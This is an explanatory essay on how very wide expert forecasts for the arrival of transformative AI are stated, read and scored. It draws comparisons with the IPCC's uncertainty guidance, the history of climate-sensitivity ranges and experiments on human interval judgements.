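# Eliciting and scoring very wide expert ranges for the arrival of transformative AI

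## What a very wide AI forecast says and leaves out

An AI timeline is a forecast of when artificial intelligence will reach some level of ability or effect on the world. The two most common targets are artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches humans across most cognitive work, and transformative AI, meaning AI that changes the world on a civilisational scale. Forecasters disagree about the dates by decades. When asked for a year, many give only a range, sometimes one so wide that it sounds like a refusal to answer.

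John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", gave an early and extreme example of a wide forecast. In notes dated 30 December 1972, he argued that DARPA, the research agency of the US Defense Department, should continue funding AI and his own Stanford project. The ultimate goal was programs with all the intellectual abilities of humans, and he thought nobody could say how far off that was more precisely than "between five years and five hundred years", because researchers had not yet fully identified the main problems. The field needed "some major stroke of genius", possibly more than one. Human-level intelligence might follow within a few years of that stroke, or it might take many successive discoveries.

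The two ends of McCarthy's range come from two accounts of how the problem might be structured. He did not say how likely he thought either account was.

More than fifty years later, Toby Ord, a philosopher and senior researcher at Oxford's AI Governance Initiative, gives much the same reason for a range nearly as striking. He told the interviewer Rob Wiblin in *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong* (2026) that AI systems keep going from weak to near-perfect scores on each new benchmark, but nobody knows how many benchmarks are left, and there may be one more layer of capability to master or ten. In *Broad Timelines*, an essay published by Forethought earlier that year, Ord had given a median of 2038 for transformative AI and an 80% interval of 3 to 100 years.

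McCarthy's range lacks that "80%", which is called the coverage of a range. Suppose an engineer inspects a bridge and forecasts a 10% chance that it will need its first major repair within 5 years, a 50% chance within 12 years, and a 90% chance within 40 years. These dates are the 10%, 50% and 90% quantiles of the forecast, and the 50% quantile is also called the median. The range from 5 to 40 years has 80% coverage because the engineer gives an 80% probability that the true date falls inside it. The survival probability at a given date is the chance that the bridge has not yet needed a major repair, so it is 90% at year 5 and 10% at year 40.

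To judge whether the engineer is any good, the bridge's owner needs forecasts for many bridges. An engineer is well calibrated if the stated probabilities match the outcomes, so if the engineer gives 80% ranges for twenty bridges, about sixteen repairs should fall inside their ranges. If a colleague answers "1 to 200 years, 80%" for every bridge, all twenty repairs will probably fall inside, which means the ranges are too wide for an 80% probability. Sharpness is how concentrated a forecast is, whether or not it is right, so a third engineer who always answers "10 to 12 years" gives very sharp forecasts even though most of them are wrong.

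Transformative AI will arrive at most once, so nobody can check a forecaster's calibration on it by counting how often their ranges contain the outcome. This is why the information a bare range leaves out matters so much.

### What the two numbers omit

Daniel Kokotajlo and Eli Lifland are forecasters at the AI Futures Project, the group behind the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. In January 2026 they published forecasts for the arrival of superintelligence. Kokotajlo's 10% and 90% quantiles were 2027 and 2195, a gap of 168 years, and Lifland's were 2028 and 2165, a gap of 137 years. The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025) defines superintelligence as an AI that leads the best humans on nearly every cognitive task by twice as much as those humans lead the median professional. Kokotajlo and Lifland have also forecast less demanding milestones, and their ranges for those are very different.

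| Forecaster | Event | 10% quantile | 90% quantile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ord | Transformative AI | 2029 | 2126 |
| Kokotajlo | AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks | 2027 | after 2050 |
| Kokotajlo | Superintelligence | 2027 | 2195 |
| Lifland | AI that can replace an AI project's entire coding staff | mid-2027 | 2085 |
| Lifland | Superintelligence | 2028 | 2165 |

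The early end of Kokotajlo's range stays the same while the late end moves by more than a century. This fits the group's model, in which some simulated futures go from fully automated AI research to superintelligence in months, while in others the acceleration fades and superintelligence doesn't arrive until there is more computing power. Someone who heard only "2027 to 2195" could not know that the long tail comes mostly from this last step between automated research and superintelligence.

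Ord acknowledges that his threshold is looser. He first gives examples joined by "or": AI that could take over from humanity if it were misaligned, has made half of all people permanently unemployable, or has doubled the global rate of technological progress. For his own distribution, he requires AI that could take over *and* is doubling the rate of scientific and technological progress. An event that needs both conditions cannot come earlier than one that needs only one of them, and it might come much later.

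The dates covered by McCarthy's range of 5 to 500 years depend on when the count starts. Counted from 1972, the range runs from 1977 to 2472, but someone who repeats it in 2026 means 2031 to 2526. If a forecaster gives the same number of years every year without a date, the early end of the range moves a year later each time and is never reached.

Assuming equal tails, McCarthy's range implies a 10% chance of human-level AI by 1977 if he meant it as an 80% interval, but a 0.5% chance if he meant it as a 99% interval. That difference might reasonably have mattered to DARPA.

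An 80% range doesn't specify how the probability is distributed inside it, and Ord's essay has enough extra numbers to show how much this matters. If the 80% were spread evenly over the years from 3 to 100, the median would fall at about 51 years, in the late 2070s. Ord's median is 12 years away. He also gives about a one in five chance to transformative AI within five years, compared with about 12% under the even spread. He uses the one in five to decide whether to write a new book. Because a book takes about five years to have its effect, he reduces its expected value by a fifth and concludes that it is still worth writing. When the expert hasn't supplied a shape, as with McCarthy, choosing one is a problem of fitting a distribution.

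Forecasters who publish a full probability distribution can still be misread. Kokotajlo's single most likely year for the arrival of AI at the level of top experts is 2028, but he gives only a 27% chance that it arrives by then, and his median is 2030. According to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027* (2026), several newspapers compared the group's old most likely year with its new median and reported the difference as a delay. The median had moved from 2028 to the end of 2030, which is a smaller change than that comparison suggested.

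An 80% interval leaves 20% of the probability outside it. By convention half lies on each side, but a forecaster can split it differently, and a listener can't tell without asking. The upper tail combines the chance that the event will come very late with the chance that it will never come. If a forecaster gives probability *q* to "never", the probability that the event hasn't happened yet falls towards *q* over time but not below it, so there is no 90% quantile if *q* exceeds 10%. Kokotajlo's 90% quantile of 2195 therefore implies at most a 10% chance that superintelligence never arrives. Ord's last 10% covers everything from 2126 to never. McCarthy gave no probability for his upper tail.

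In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Kokotajlo, Lifland and a colleague acknowledged that they had not made clear whether they were forecasting what would actually happen or what would happen if nobody slowed AI down. Their supplementary notes had implied the first, but some of the forecasters had explicitly assumed the second. They now forecast on the condition that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. This is different from forecasting the actual arrival date, and if governments do step in, the forecast may never face a clean test. McCarthy's range is unclear about the same thing, in a document whose whole purpose was to keep the funding going.

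### Ord's case for breadth

Ord thinks nearly everyone should hold a distribution like his. He argues, on two grounds, that a broad distribution is the "correct epistemic response" when experts go on disagreeing.

The first argument for a wide range is that informed people disagree. Dario Amodei, the head of the AI company Anthropic, wrote in early 2025 that AI equivalent to a "country of geniuses in a datacenter" might come by 2026 or 2027 and would almost certainly come no later than 2030. Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the research group Epoch AI, has a median of 2045 for the full automation of remote work. Both are informed and draw on different evidence. Ord argues that anyone who settles on a narrow range must give very little chance to some of these peers seeing things more clearly, "when that actually happens half the time". A forecaster can instead mix the experts' distributions. If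 one expert gives 90% to arrival by some date and another gives 10%, a listener with no way to choose between them averages the two to 50%, and the mixture is wider than either expert's distribution.

Ord's second reason is that each expert's own forecast is already broad. In 2023 Kokotajlo, Erdil and the researcher Ajeya Cotra each forecast when AI could replace 99% of fully remote jobs. Their medians were far apart, but the three distributions had the same skewed shape and overlapped a lot, and Ord thinks simply mixing them would be a reasonable choice.

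The second ground seems stronger. Some of the disagreement behind the first arises because the forecasts are about different events, such as a country of geniuses and full automation of remote work, and averaging them produces a wide distribution that describes neither event. The 2023 comparison avoids this because all three forecasters answered the same question. The forecasters' own histories also support a wide range. Lifland's median for AGI was 2060 in 2021, 2050 in mid-2022, 2032 at the end of 2024 and 2035 by November 2025. Anyone whose best guess has moved that far in under five years has reason to distrust a narrow range around the current one.

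Not everyone accepts the peer argument. One reader of the essay, who put a 50% chance on the full automation of AI research within five years, replied that deferring to other experts made the distribution only a bit wider and the median only a bit later. This reader and Ord disagree about how much weight to give other people's judgement after studying the arguments oneself, and the fact that experts disagree doesn't settle that.

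### Can anyone hold such a forecast to account?

A range this wide is nearly impossible to get wrong. McCarthy's would be wrong only if human-level AI arrived before 1977 or had still not arrived by the end of 2472, and nobody who heard his forecast will live to check the later date. A forecaster who fears embarrassment can always widen the range. A wide range also lets listeners choose whichever date suits them. Ord warns against this, comparing a minister who picks a convenient date from the credible range to a mayor who hears that the volcano next to the town has a 20% chance of erupting next year and carries on as if it won't.

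Ord objects to giving a single year because most people hear it as "the moment they are allowed to start complaining" that the event hasn't happened. He expects some of this in 2027, because so many people took the *AI 2027* scenario for a firm prediction. A single year is easy to check, but it misstates what most of these forecasters believe.

The worry about accountability applies most to a range given without probabilities. Once a forecaster attaches probabilities, widening the range involves a tradeoff, because putting more probability on the 2090s means putting less on the 2030s. Ord's distribution puts about a fifth of its probability on arrival by 2031, while Amodei was almost certain of arrival by 2030. Allowing for their different thresholds, one of these forecasts will look a good deal better than the other within about five years, long before Ord's interval ends in 2126.

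### When people disagree about whether it has happened

All of this assumes that someone can tell when the event has occurred. Forecasters call that judgment "resolution," and as of late 2026 it is in dispute for AGI.

On 3 September 2026 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. At the press briefing, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, called AGI a "gray, fuzzy thing" and closed with "Welcome to the AGI era", according to a report in *The New Stack* cited in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). When asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said that the term no longer triggered anything in OpenAI's contract with Microsoft and had become a "mission concept or spiritual concept". Days later Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, announced that AGI had arrived. According to the AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026), neither man named a definition or a test, and no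 generally accepted test exists. One of Astra's most impressive results depended heavily on the test set-up. On ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar interactive puzzles, it scored 62.7% under the organisers' standard set-up and 99.9% when the software around it preserved its reasoning between requests. The organisers caution that even a perfect score would not prove AGI.

Definitions of AGI measure different things, so a system can meet one without meeting the others. OpenAI's 2018 charter defines AGI as highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work. Huxiu's *GPT-6已经这么强，为什么我们还不肯叫它AGI？* (2026), an article on a Chinese business site, compares this with three other definitions. AI researcher François Chollet's is based on how efficiently a system learns, Google DeepMind's on a profile of cognitive abilities, and Anthropic's on speeding up research. Some people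 think AGI has already arrived. Blaise Agüera y Arcas of Google argued in 2023, with Peter Norvig, that the language models of that time were AGI, and he still holds that view in Musser's *AI labs are claiming "AGI" is imminent* (2026). In the same article, Joscha Bach, an early AGI researcher, replies that a truly intelligent system would not need the entire internet to learn.

A Huxiu article takes the dispute over whether AGI has arrived as evidence that it has not, reasoning that a real crossing would end the argument. Ord's analogy suggests that we should expect dispute near the threshold. He imagines hikers climbing into a cloud who cannot agree at any step that they are now inside, because the haze thickens gradually, but who all agree once they are above it that they passed through. In early 2026 he already thought it debatable whether current systems counted as AGI, though his own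 bar was a bit higher. 吴 (2026), in *AGI 怎样才算真的来了？*, reports a more awkward possibility, raised by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, that AGI may blend so smoothly into existing growth that nobody finds the turning point even afterwards.

The choice of threshold can move the forecast date more than any new evidence about AI has. AI Futures Project cites a 2023 survey of AI researchers whose median was 2047 under one wording of the question and 2116 under another. Helen Toner, a former member of OpenAI's board, prefers "human-level AI" to "AGI" because it makes the vagueness visible by prompting the question "human-level at what?". Ord, who uses a vague threshold, told a reader who asked for a measurable one that he knew of no precise definition that would serve his purpose, which is to know when the work of making AI safe must be finished. A precise target such as "99% of remote jobs" would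 require him to forecast how hard the last 1% are, including jobs that people might reserve for humans for legal or personal reasons.

That choice is sensible for planning but makes scoring harder. Forecasting sites such as Metaculus write detailed resolution criteria to avoid the problem, but these criteria have problems too. In a January 2026 exchange under Vasco Grilo's *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?*, a commenter pointed out that a system nobody would call general might meet every listed condition, which would reward people who forecast early arrival. The commenter added that the question might instead prove too ambiguous ever to resolve, which would reward people who forecast late arrival. Grilo agreed with both points, but replied that the Metaculus question in his post was about superintelligent AI and that its criteria do require a very intelligent and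 very general system.

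## How climate assessors attach probabilities to ranges

Climate scientists have published wide expert ranges for decades. The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the United Nations body that assesses climate research for governments, has written rules for when a range can be given a probability. The current version, *Guidance Note for Lead Authors of the IPCC Fifth Assessment Report* (Mastrandrea, Field and colleagues, 2010), followed a July 2010 meeting at Stanford and sets out a common vocabulary in four pages.

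The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) needed a common way to express uncertainty because its three working groups had come to use different ones. According to the IPCC (2018), Working Group I, which covers physical science, mostly used probability terms in the Fourth Assessment Report (AR4, 2007). Working Group II, which covers impacts, used both probability terms and statements of confidence. Working Group III, which covers ways to cut emissions, used neither and only rated the evidence and the experts' agreement about it.

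### Confidence and likelihood

Mastrandrea and colleagues gave authors two separate scales, one of which is confidence, a judgement of how well a finding is supported. Authors rate the evidence as limited, medium or robust and the agreement among experts as low, medium or high, then combine the two ratings into one of five confidence levels from "very low" to "very high". Confidence has no numbers attached, and authors must not treat it as a probability, though some theorists have since modelled it with sets of probabilities.

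Likelihood is a probability, expressed in one of seven terms:

| Term | Probability of the outcome |
|---|---|
| Virtually certain | 99–100% |
| Very likely | 90–100% |
| Likely | 66–100% |
| About as likely as not | 33–66% |
| Unlikely | 0–33% |
| Very unlikely | 0–10% |
| Exceptionally unlikely | 0–1% |

The categories overlap, so an outcome with a 95% probability is both "very likely" and "likely", which covers everything from about 66% to 100%. The boundaries are deliberately fuzzy, so an author who puts an outcome at 64% could reasonably call it likely. Authors should choose the most informative wording, and where they know enough, they should replace the terms with a range of probabilities, such as 90–95%, or a full distribution. Lay readers often attach quite different numbers to the same words.

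Assessors must not use "about as likely as not" to express a lack of knowledge. Someone who has tossed a coin a thousand times can use the phrase for the chance of heads. Someone with no idea whether human-level AI will arrive by 2060 may also want to answer "fifty-fifty", but has no evidence that favors 50% over 20% or 80%. Under the 2010 rules, that person should report limited evidence and low agreement, and give no probability.

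### Two AI forecasts on the IPCC's ladder

For AI timelines, the most useful part of the guidance is a list of six situations, lettered A to F, that sets out what experts may report given what they know.

| Rung | What the experts know | What they may report |
|---|---|---|
| A | The variable is ambiguous, or its causes are poorly known or impossible to measure | Ratings of evidence and agreement, with no confidence level |
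| B | The sign, but not the size | Confidence, when possible |
| C | An order of magnitude | Confidence, when possible |
| D | A range, from analysis or expert judgement | A probability for the range when possible, otherwise confidence alone |
| E | A probability for an event or a range of outcomes | That probability, provided confidence is high or very high |
| F | A full probability distribution | The curve or its percentiles, provided confidence is high or very high |

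McCarthy's range fits rung A fairly well, because he said that researchers had not yet identified the main problems. An IPCC author in his position would write "limited evidence, low agreement" and explain what the date depends on, as McCarthy did, but would not attach a probability to the range.

A more generous assessor could try to place McCarthy on a higher rung. On rung B, the closest equivalent to the sign of an arrival date is whether the event will happen at all, and McCarthy seems to have assumed that it would. He fails rung C because his range of 5 to 500 years spans two orders of magnitude and he could not say which one was right. Rung D only requires a range based on expert judgement, which he had. On that rung, the assessor assigns a probability if possible and otherwise only a level of confidence. McCarthy gave no probability, and nobody can add one for him without making it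 up, so an assessor can attach at most a confidence statement to his range and cannot place it on rung E or F.

Even that confidence statement would be of little use, because it is easy to have high confidence in a range that excludes so little. Mastrandrea and colleagues warn authors against findings "so general that they lose substantive meaning", and this may well be one.

Ord's 80% interval of 3 to 100 years meets rung D's full requirement because it gives a range with a probability. In IPCC terms, arrival within the interval is "likely", but 80% is more precise because "likely" could also mean 70% or 98%. Assessors are also asked to give the probability outside the range at rung D and percentiles at rung F, and Ord has published both.

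Rungs E and F require high confidence, which normally needs strong evidence and broad agreement. Ord's first argument for a wide distribution is that informed people disagree, so an IPCC author would probably leave his forecast on rung D and write something like "80% probability, low confidence".

Ord could reply that the interval already accounts for the disagreement. Although nobody can be highly confident in a narrow forecast, one might be in a forecast that is wide *because* the experts disagree. The guidance doesn't settle whether this is legitimate, and IPCC authors are divided. According to *Confidence levels and likelihood terms in IPCC reports* (Kause, Bruine de Bruin and colleagues, 2022), some treat confidence and likelihood as interchangeable, while others treat confidence as a separate judgment about the quality of a probability estimate. If confidence is a separate judgment,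 "80%, low confidence" makes sense, since it means that the 80% has a weak basis and may change a lot. If the two are interchangeable, the phrase is close to a contradiction, and a forecaster with low confidence should already have widened the interval.

Whichever view one takes, rung D also requires authors to explain what determined the ends of a range. AR4 left the sliding of polar ice sheets into the sea out of its sea-level assessment because its possible speed could not be quantified, and noted the omission. *Uncertainty* (2022), a chapter in a Cambridge University Press book on the IPCC, notes that this matters in practice because levees built for the middle of the projections are very different from levees built for the high end. An AI forecaster who gives a range conditional on nobody slowing AI down makes the same kind of omission, and a government planner would need to know about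 it.

### Forty years of one wide range

The best documented wide range in science is probably the one for equilibrium climate sensitivity, the eventual rise in global average temperature if atmospheric carbon dioxide doubles and stays at that level until the climate settles. Nobody has observed this, so experts had to give a range without any outcomes to check it against, as they do for transformative AI.

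In 1979 a panel led by the meteorologist Jule Charney reported to the US National Academy of Sciences that the most probable warming from a doubling of CO2 was near 3°C, "with a probable error of ±1.5°C". The panel had results from two climate modellers, Syukuro Manabe, whose model gave about 2°C, and James Hansen, whose model gave about 4°C. Manabe later told the journalist Richard Kerr, who published the story in *Science* in 2004, that Charney got the range of 1.5 to 4.5°C by subtracting half a degree from the lower number and adding half a degree to the higher one. As with McCarthy's range, the two ends came from different pictures of the problem.

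Its coverage was unclear from the start. In older statistics, a "probable error" marks an interval with a 50% chance of containing the truth, but many later readers treated the range as something much safer. The numbers then hardly moved for decades, while their meaning did:

| Assessment | Range for climate sensitivity | Coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Charney panel, 1979 | 1.5–4.5°C | "Probable error" |
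| First and second IPCC reports, 1990 and 1995 | 1.5–4.5°C | None stated |
| Third report, 2001 | 1.5–4.5°C | Likely |
| Fourth report (AR4), 2007 | 2–4.5°C | Likely |
| Fifth report (AR5), 2013 | 1.5–4.5°C | Likely |
| Sixth report (AR6), 2021 | 2.5–4°C | Likely |
| Sixth report (AR6), 2021 | 2–5°C | Very likely |

Jeroen van der Sluijs and colleagues argued in 1998 that the unchanged range had become an anchor, which scientists and policymakers could all hold on to because each group could interpret it in its own way. To guard against anchoring, the 2010 guidance advises authors to watch for estimates that stay too close to earlier versions, and suggests that each team member write down a personal assessment before the group discussion starts.

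The likelihood terms made the later ranges more informative, though less than one might hope. AR4 judged that the sensitivity was "likely" between 2 and 4.5°C, with a best estimate of 3°C, and that values below 1.5°C were very unlikely. It set no upper limit, warning only that values well above 4.5°C could not be excluded. AR5 gave probabilities for both tails, judging values below 1°C extremely unlikely (0–5%) and values above 6°C very unlikely (0–10%). Together these imply at least an 85% probability of a value between 1 and 6°C. AR5 also lowered the bottom of the likely range back to 1.5°C, largely because estimates from the recent temperature record were low, and gave no best estimate because its lines of evidence disagreed. AR6 was the first to give a "very likely" range.

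To calculate with these statements, researchers needed a probability distribution. Joeri Rogelj, Malte Meinshausen and Reto Knutti (2012), in *Global warming under old and new scenarios using IPCC climate sensitivity range estimates*, constructed one for climate sensitivity that agreed with AR4's assessment. They used it in a simplified climate model constrained by observed historical warming to estimate the probabilities of different amounts of warming under each emissions scenario. This let them compare the scenarios of one IPCC report with those of the next on the same basis.

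However, AR4's wording is consistent with more than one probability curve, and the choice of curve matters most in the tails. An analyst could use a lognormal distribution (a bell curve on a logarithmic scale) centred on 3°C, with equal probability below 2°C and above 4.5°C. If "likely" means exactly 66%, the chance of a sensitivity above 6°C is about 5%. If it means 90%, which AR4's definition also permits, the chance is about 0.25%. This twentyfold difference would matter a great deal to someone deciding how much to spend on avoiding extreme warming.

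The high end was also hard to pin down for a physical reason, which Gerard Roe and Marcia Baker explained in *Science* in 2007. Doubling carbon dioxide would warm the planet by about 1.2°C on its own, and feedbacks such as extra water vapour amplify this. If the feedbacks add up to a fraction *f*, the total warming is 1.2 / (1 − *f*). With *f* = 0.6, the warming is 3°C. Lowering *f* by 0.13 gives about 2.3°C and raising it by 0.13 gives about 4.4°C, so a symmetric error in the feedback produces a lopsided error in the warming. AI timelines are probably lopsided in a similar way, because the time to arrival is the remaining distance divided by the speed of progress. If the central estimate is 12 years, progress 50% faster brings arrival in 8 years and progress 50% slower delays it to 24.

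### What narrowed it, and whether AI has an equivalent

The assessed range of climate sensitivity shrank because researchers stopped relying mainly on the spread of models and combined several kinds of evidence that could be wrong for different reasons. Better models did not narrow the range, since those available for AR6 gave sensitivities from 1.8 to 5.6°C, the widest spread since the 1990s.

Steven Sherwood and colleagues did this most explicitly in 2020, in *An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence*. They used three lines:

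- the physics of individual feedbacks, especially clouds, studied with satellites and detailed simulations
- the warming observed since the nineteenth century
- the climates of the distant past, including the last ice age, when the planet was roughly 5°C colder

*An Assessment of Earth's Climate Sensitivity Using Multiple Lines of Evidence* (2020) calculated how probable each of three lines of evidence would be at each possible value of the sensitivity, then multiplied the results. A value therefore had to fit all three reasonably well to receive a high probability. A sensitivity of 1.5°C would require clouds to dampen warming, but studies suggest that clouds amplify it. The historical record does little to rule out high values, since air pollution may have masked part of the warming, but high values are hard to reconcile with the evidence from ancient climates. The resulting 66% range was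 2.6 to 3.9°C, and it stayed within 2.3 to 4.5°C under different assumptions. AR6 reached a similar answer from similar evidence a year later.

AI timelines currently lack evidence comparable to that in climate science. Forecasters can extrapolate benchmark scores and computing power, model how AI might speed up its own development, and survey experts, but the models take the same trends as inputs and the experts have seen the same benchmarks. If those trends are a poor guide to how much progress remains, all of these methods will fail together. Agreement between them is therefore weaker evidence than agreement between satellite measurements and evidence from ice-age climates. Past technological revolutions offer a loose comparison, but there has been no earlier transition to machines of human-level ability on which to test a model.

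Unlike the arrival date of AI, climate sensitivity is also a single, fixed quantity with an agreed definition. The forecasts reflect this difference. The best estimate of climate sensitivity was 3°C in both 1979 and 2021, whereas Lifland's median date for AGI has moved by more than two decades since 2021.

AI forecasters have one source of evidence that the climate assessors lacked, the passing of time. Each year without arrival rules out the earliest part of the range, and what AI systems can do by then is evidence about the rest. This may well trim the early end of Ord's interval within a decade. It will trim the late end much less, because a slow decade would be compatible with arrival in 2050 or 2120.

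### How consistently authors use the scales

A shared vocabulary only helps if experts use it the same way, and the evidence on that is fairly discouraging. In 2018 Kause and colleagues surveyed experts working on the IPCC's sixth round of reports. Among the physical scientists, 81% said they followed the guidance on confidence always or very frequently, compared with 53% of the social scientists and 50% of the engineers. Only 16 physical scientists answered the questions on the guidance, so the 81% figure is rough, but the ordering fits the history of the working groups.

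The researchers then showed the experts IPCC terms and asked what probability range each one meant. They counted an answer as accurate if it fell inside the official range. For "likely", half of the answers were accurate when the term was paired with high confidence, but only 18% were with medium confidence. For "very unlikely", the figures were 42% and 20%. Medium confidence moved the experts' numbers towards 50% and widened their ranges, which suggests that many of them factor confidence into the probability even though the guidance keeps the two separate. The test is somewhat strict, since an expert who read "likely" as 60–90% would count as wrong, and the official boundaries are supposed to be fuzzy.

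Under the guidance, authors should give no confidence level when evidence and agreement are both low, but only 12% of the experts who saw that combination declined to give one. People tend to use a scale when they are given one, so a panel asked to rate a forecast like McCarthy's "5 to 500 years" would probably attach a confidence level that the rules do not allow.

Some authors reject the scales on principle. One told Kause and colleagues that evidence and agreement cannot be "squashed into a single confidence statement". Another asked what the likelihood would be "that mainstream neoclassic economics is right about things". Social scientists complained that the scales are a poor fit for choices, values and behaviour. The arrival of AI depends on these much more than the warming from doubled carbon dioxide does. Scott Janzwood's *Confident, likely, or both?* examined three special reports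 published after AR5 and found that authors were using confidence terms more and more but were still confused by the differences between the scales.

At the 2021 session that approved AR6's physical science summary, the Saudi delegation objected to the word "unequivocally" and repeatedly pressed for findings in calibrated or numerical terms. *Uncertainty* interprets this as a way to slow the meeting and cast doubt on statements that were hard to quantify. The German delegation, by contrast, asked why some findings needed an uncertainty term at all.

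The IPCC has not so far changed the rules for its Seventh Assessment Report (AR7), which is still being drafted. In October 2025, members of its executive committee wanted authors to discuss uncertainty language earlier than in previous rounds, ideally at their first meetings, but some doubted that the working groups could ever align fully, according to the minutes (IPCC, 2026). The IPCC's *Background material* (2026) for a February workshop, which the panel has not endorsed, still cites the 2010 note as the basis for confidence statements and suggests adding more detailed guidance for particular kinds of evidence. The panel also planned a small expert meeting in Athens in December 2026 on making its reports clearer, according to its March minutes (IPCC, 2026). As of 4 December, governments had still not agreed when to publish the reports, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget,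 but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026).

The most concrete proposal for change is *Operationalising the IPCC uncertainty guidance for climate policy evaluation*, by Miersch, Lamb and colleagues, including Mastrandrea, the first author of the 2010 note. They argue that confidence statements, which often rest on expert judgement, should instead come from a repeatable process based on systematic reviews of studies. Their method is for quantitative evaluations of policies that governments have already carried out. No such studies exist for the first arrival of transformative AI, so McCarthy's range would stay on the same rung even if the IPCC adopted the proposal.

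## Experiments on how people give and read wide ranges

The IPCC's rules forbid adding a probability to a range whose author gave none. But a listener who hears "ten to twenty years" from an AI researcher will probably attach one anyway, and psychologists have evidence about which probability would be reasonable. Since the late 1960s, they have asked people for ranges on questions with checkable answers and measured the hit rate, the share of ranges that contain the true answer.

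### Why speakers give narrow ranges

A forecast that inflation next year will be "2 to 20%" is almost certainly right but tells you little. "4 to 6%" is more useful and more likely to be wrong. Yaniv and Foster (1995), in *Graininess of Judgment Under Uncertainty*, called this a trade-off between accuracy and informativeness. In one experiment, they showed people two estimates of the number of United Nations member countries in 1987, "140 to 150" and "50 to 300", and told them that the true number was 159. Although only the wide estimate contained the true number, 90% of people thought the narrow one was better.

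If listeners prefer a useful near miss, speakers have a reason to offer one. Speakers also get credit for being informative immediately, but for being accurate only when somebody checks. With transformative AI the check may be decades away, so experts should be unusually tempted to give a narrow range.

Yaniv and Foster (1997), in *Precision and Accuracy of Judgmental Estimation*, studied the ranges that speakers give. They asked 44 University of Chicago students 42 general-knowledge questions, such as the date of the first transatlantic flight, and told them to answer as if a friend had asked in casual conversation. Each question came with several scales, some in large units such as centuries and others in small units such as single years. The students picked the scale they felt comfortable with and marked one unit on it.

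The marked units contained the truth 55% of the time. The coarsest scale was a single unit covering every possible answer, so students who chose it were automatically right. Without those answers, the hit rate was 46%.

The hit rate depended surprisingly little on how wide a unit the students chose. It was 51% on the second-coarsest scale and 56% on the finest, with a low of 37% in between. Students who knew less chose wider units, which roughly made up for their ignorance but did not raise their hit rate. A listener may therefore be wrong to assume that a wide range is a cautious one. In casual conversation, a wide range mostly indicates that the speaker knows less, and it still has about a 50% chance of containing the truth.

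Another 43 students had to give ranges that they were 95% sure contained the answer. Their ranges were not significantly wider than those of the casual-conversation group, and only 43% contained the truth. To reach 95%, the median student would have had to make the ranges 17 times as wide, and even the best student five times as wide. For example, widening a guess of 200 to 260 million for the US population fivefold gives 80 to 380 million, and widening it 17-fold puts the lower end below zero.

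Yaniv and Foster suggest treating the width of a range as a clue to the size of its error. In the casual-conversation study, about 80% of the answers had a midpoint within one and a half widths of the truth. If an AI researcher's "2030 to 2040" behaved like these answers, the listener's 80% range would be about 2020 to 2050. Some of those years have already passed without transformative AI, so the listener would have to decide where to put the probability from those years.

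### What experts do with their knowledge

People's 90% ranges typically contain the truth about half the time, according to *Overconfidence in interval estimates* (McKenzie, Liersch and Yaniv, 2008). Experts' hit rates are similar. McKenzie and his colleagues asked IT professionals and students at the University of California, San Diego, about both the IT industry and the university, to compare each group's answers on familiar and unfamiliar topics. The experts' ranges were centred closer to the truth but were also narrower, so experts and novices were about equally overconfident. In 1992, J. Edward Russo and Paul Schoemaker asked business managers for 90% ranges on questions from their own industries, and 38% to 58% of the ranges contained the truth, depending on the group.

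Expertise can therefore make a forecast more useful without making its stated coverage more reliable. An AI forecaster may know far more than the public about where AI is heading and still give "80%" ranges that would contain the truth only half the time.

People who give ranges that are too narrow may not be overconfident in the ordinary sense, because they don't seem to believe their ranges have the coverage they were asked for. In one study, people gave ten 90% ranges and then estimated how many were correct. Someone who had followed the instructions would say nine, but the average answer was six. The philosopher Matthew Mandelkern and a co-author cite this result in a forum post, along with a study in which people's 99% ranges were no wider than other people's 75% ranges. They argue that people hear a request for a range as a request for a good guess and largely ignore the unfamiliar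 percentage.

One reader of the post proposed a simpler account. In daily life people give ranges that they are about 50% sure of, and they give the same kind of range when a researcher asks for a 90% range, because a true 90% range sounds absurdly wide. Mandelkern's co-author thought the two accounts might not differ much. Another reader objected to calling the behaviour rational, since people who understood the question and whose pay depended on their calibration should do better. The co-author replied that few studies pay people in a way that rewards honest ranges, and that doing so is hard. If researchers paid for getting nine ranges out of ten right, a participant could give nine ranges from zero to infinity and one that is certain to be wrong.

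David Budescu and Ning Du found a pattern in 2007 that fits both accounts. Their participants' 90% ranges were too narrow and their 50% ranges were too wide, while their 70% ranges contained the truth about 70% of the time. If people give much the same range whatever coverage a researcher asks for, that range will happen to have the right width for some level of coverage. That level seems to be between 40% and 70%, depending on the questions.

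### Asking the question differently

Researchers have tried to get better ranges by changing the question. In 2004, Jack Soll and Joshua Klayman replaced the request for an 80% range with two questions that together define the same range. They asked for a number that had a 90% chance of being below the truth, and then for a number that had a 90% chance of being above it. Mandelkern and his co-author think this format helps because it removes a reason to give a narrow range. "60 to 80 million" sounds more informative than "50 to 100 million", but "50 million" is as complete an answer as "60 million" to a question about the low end.

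The four-step method lets respondents choose their own coverage. In *Reducing Overconfidence in the Interval Judgments of Experts*, Speirs-Bridge, Fidler and colleagues (2010) asked experts for the lowest realistic value, the highest realistic value and a best guess, and then how confident they were that the truth lay between the two limits. The 79 participants were epidemiologists, public health experts, ecologists and biologists, who predicted rates of infectious disease or populations of marine invertebrates.

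Experts choose different coverages, so the analyst must convert their ranges to a common coverage. The usual method multiplies the distance from the best guess to each end by the target coverage and divides by the expert's own coverage. Suppose an expert gives 2030 to 2050 for the arrival of transformative AI, with a best guess of 2035 and 60% confidence. To reach 80%, the analyst multiplies both distances by 80/60, which gives about 2028 to 2055. This is rather crude for arrival dates, since most forecasters think a very late arrival is more plausible than the method implies.

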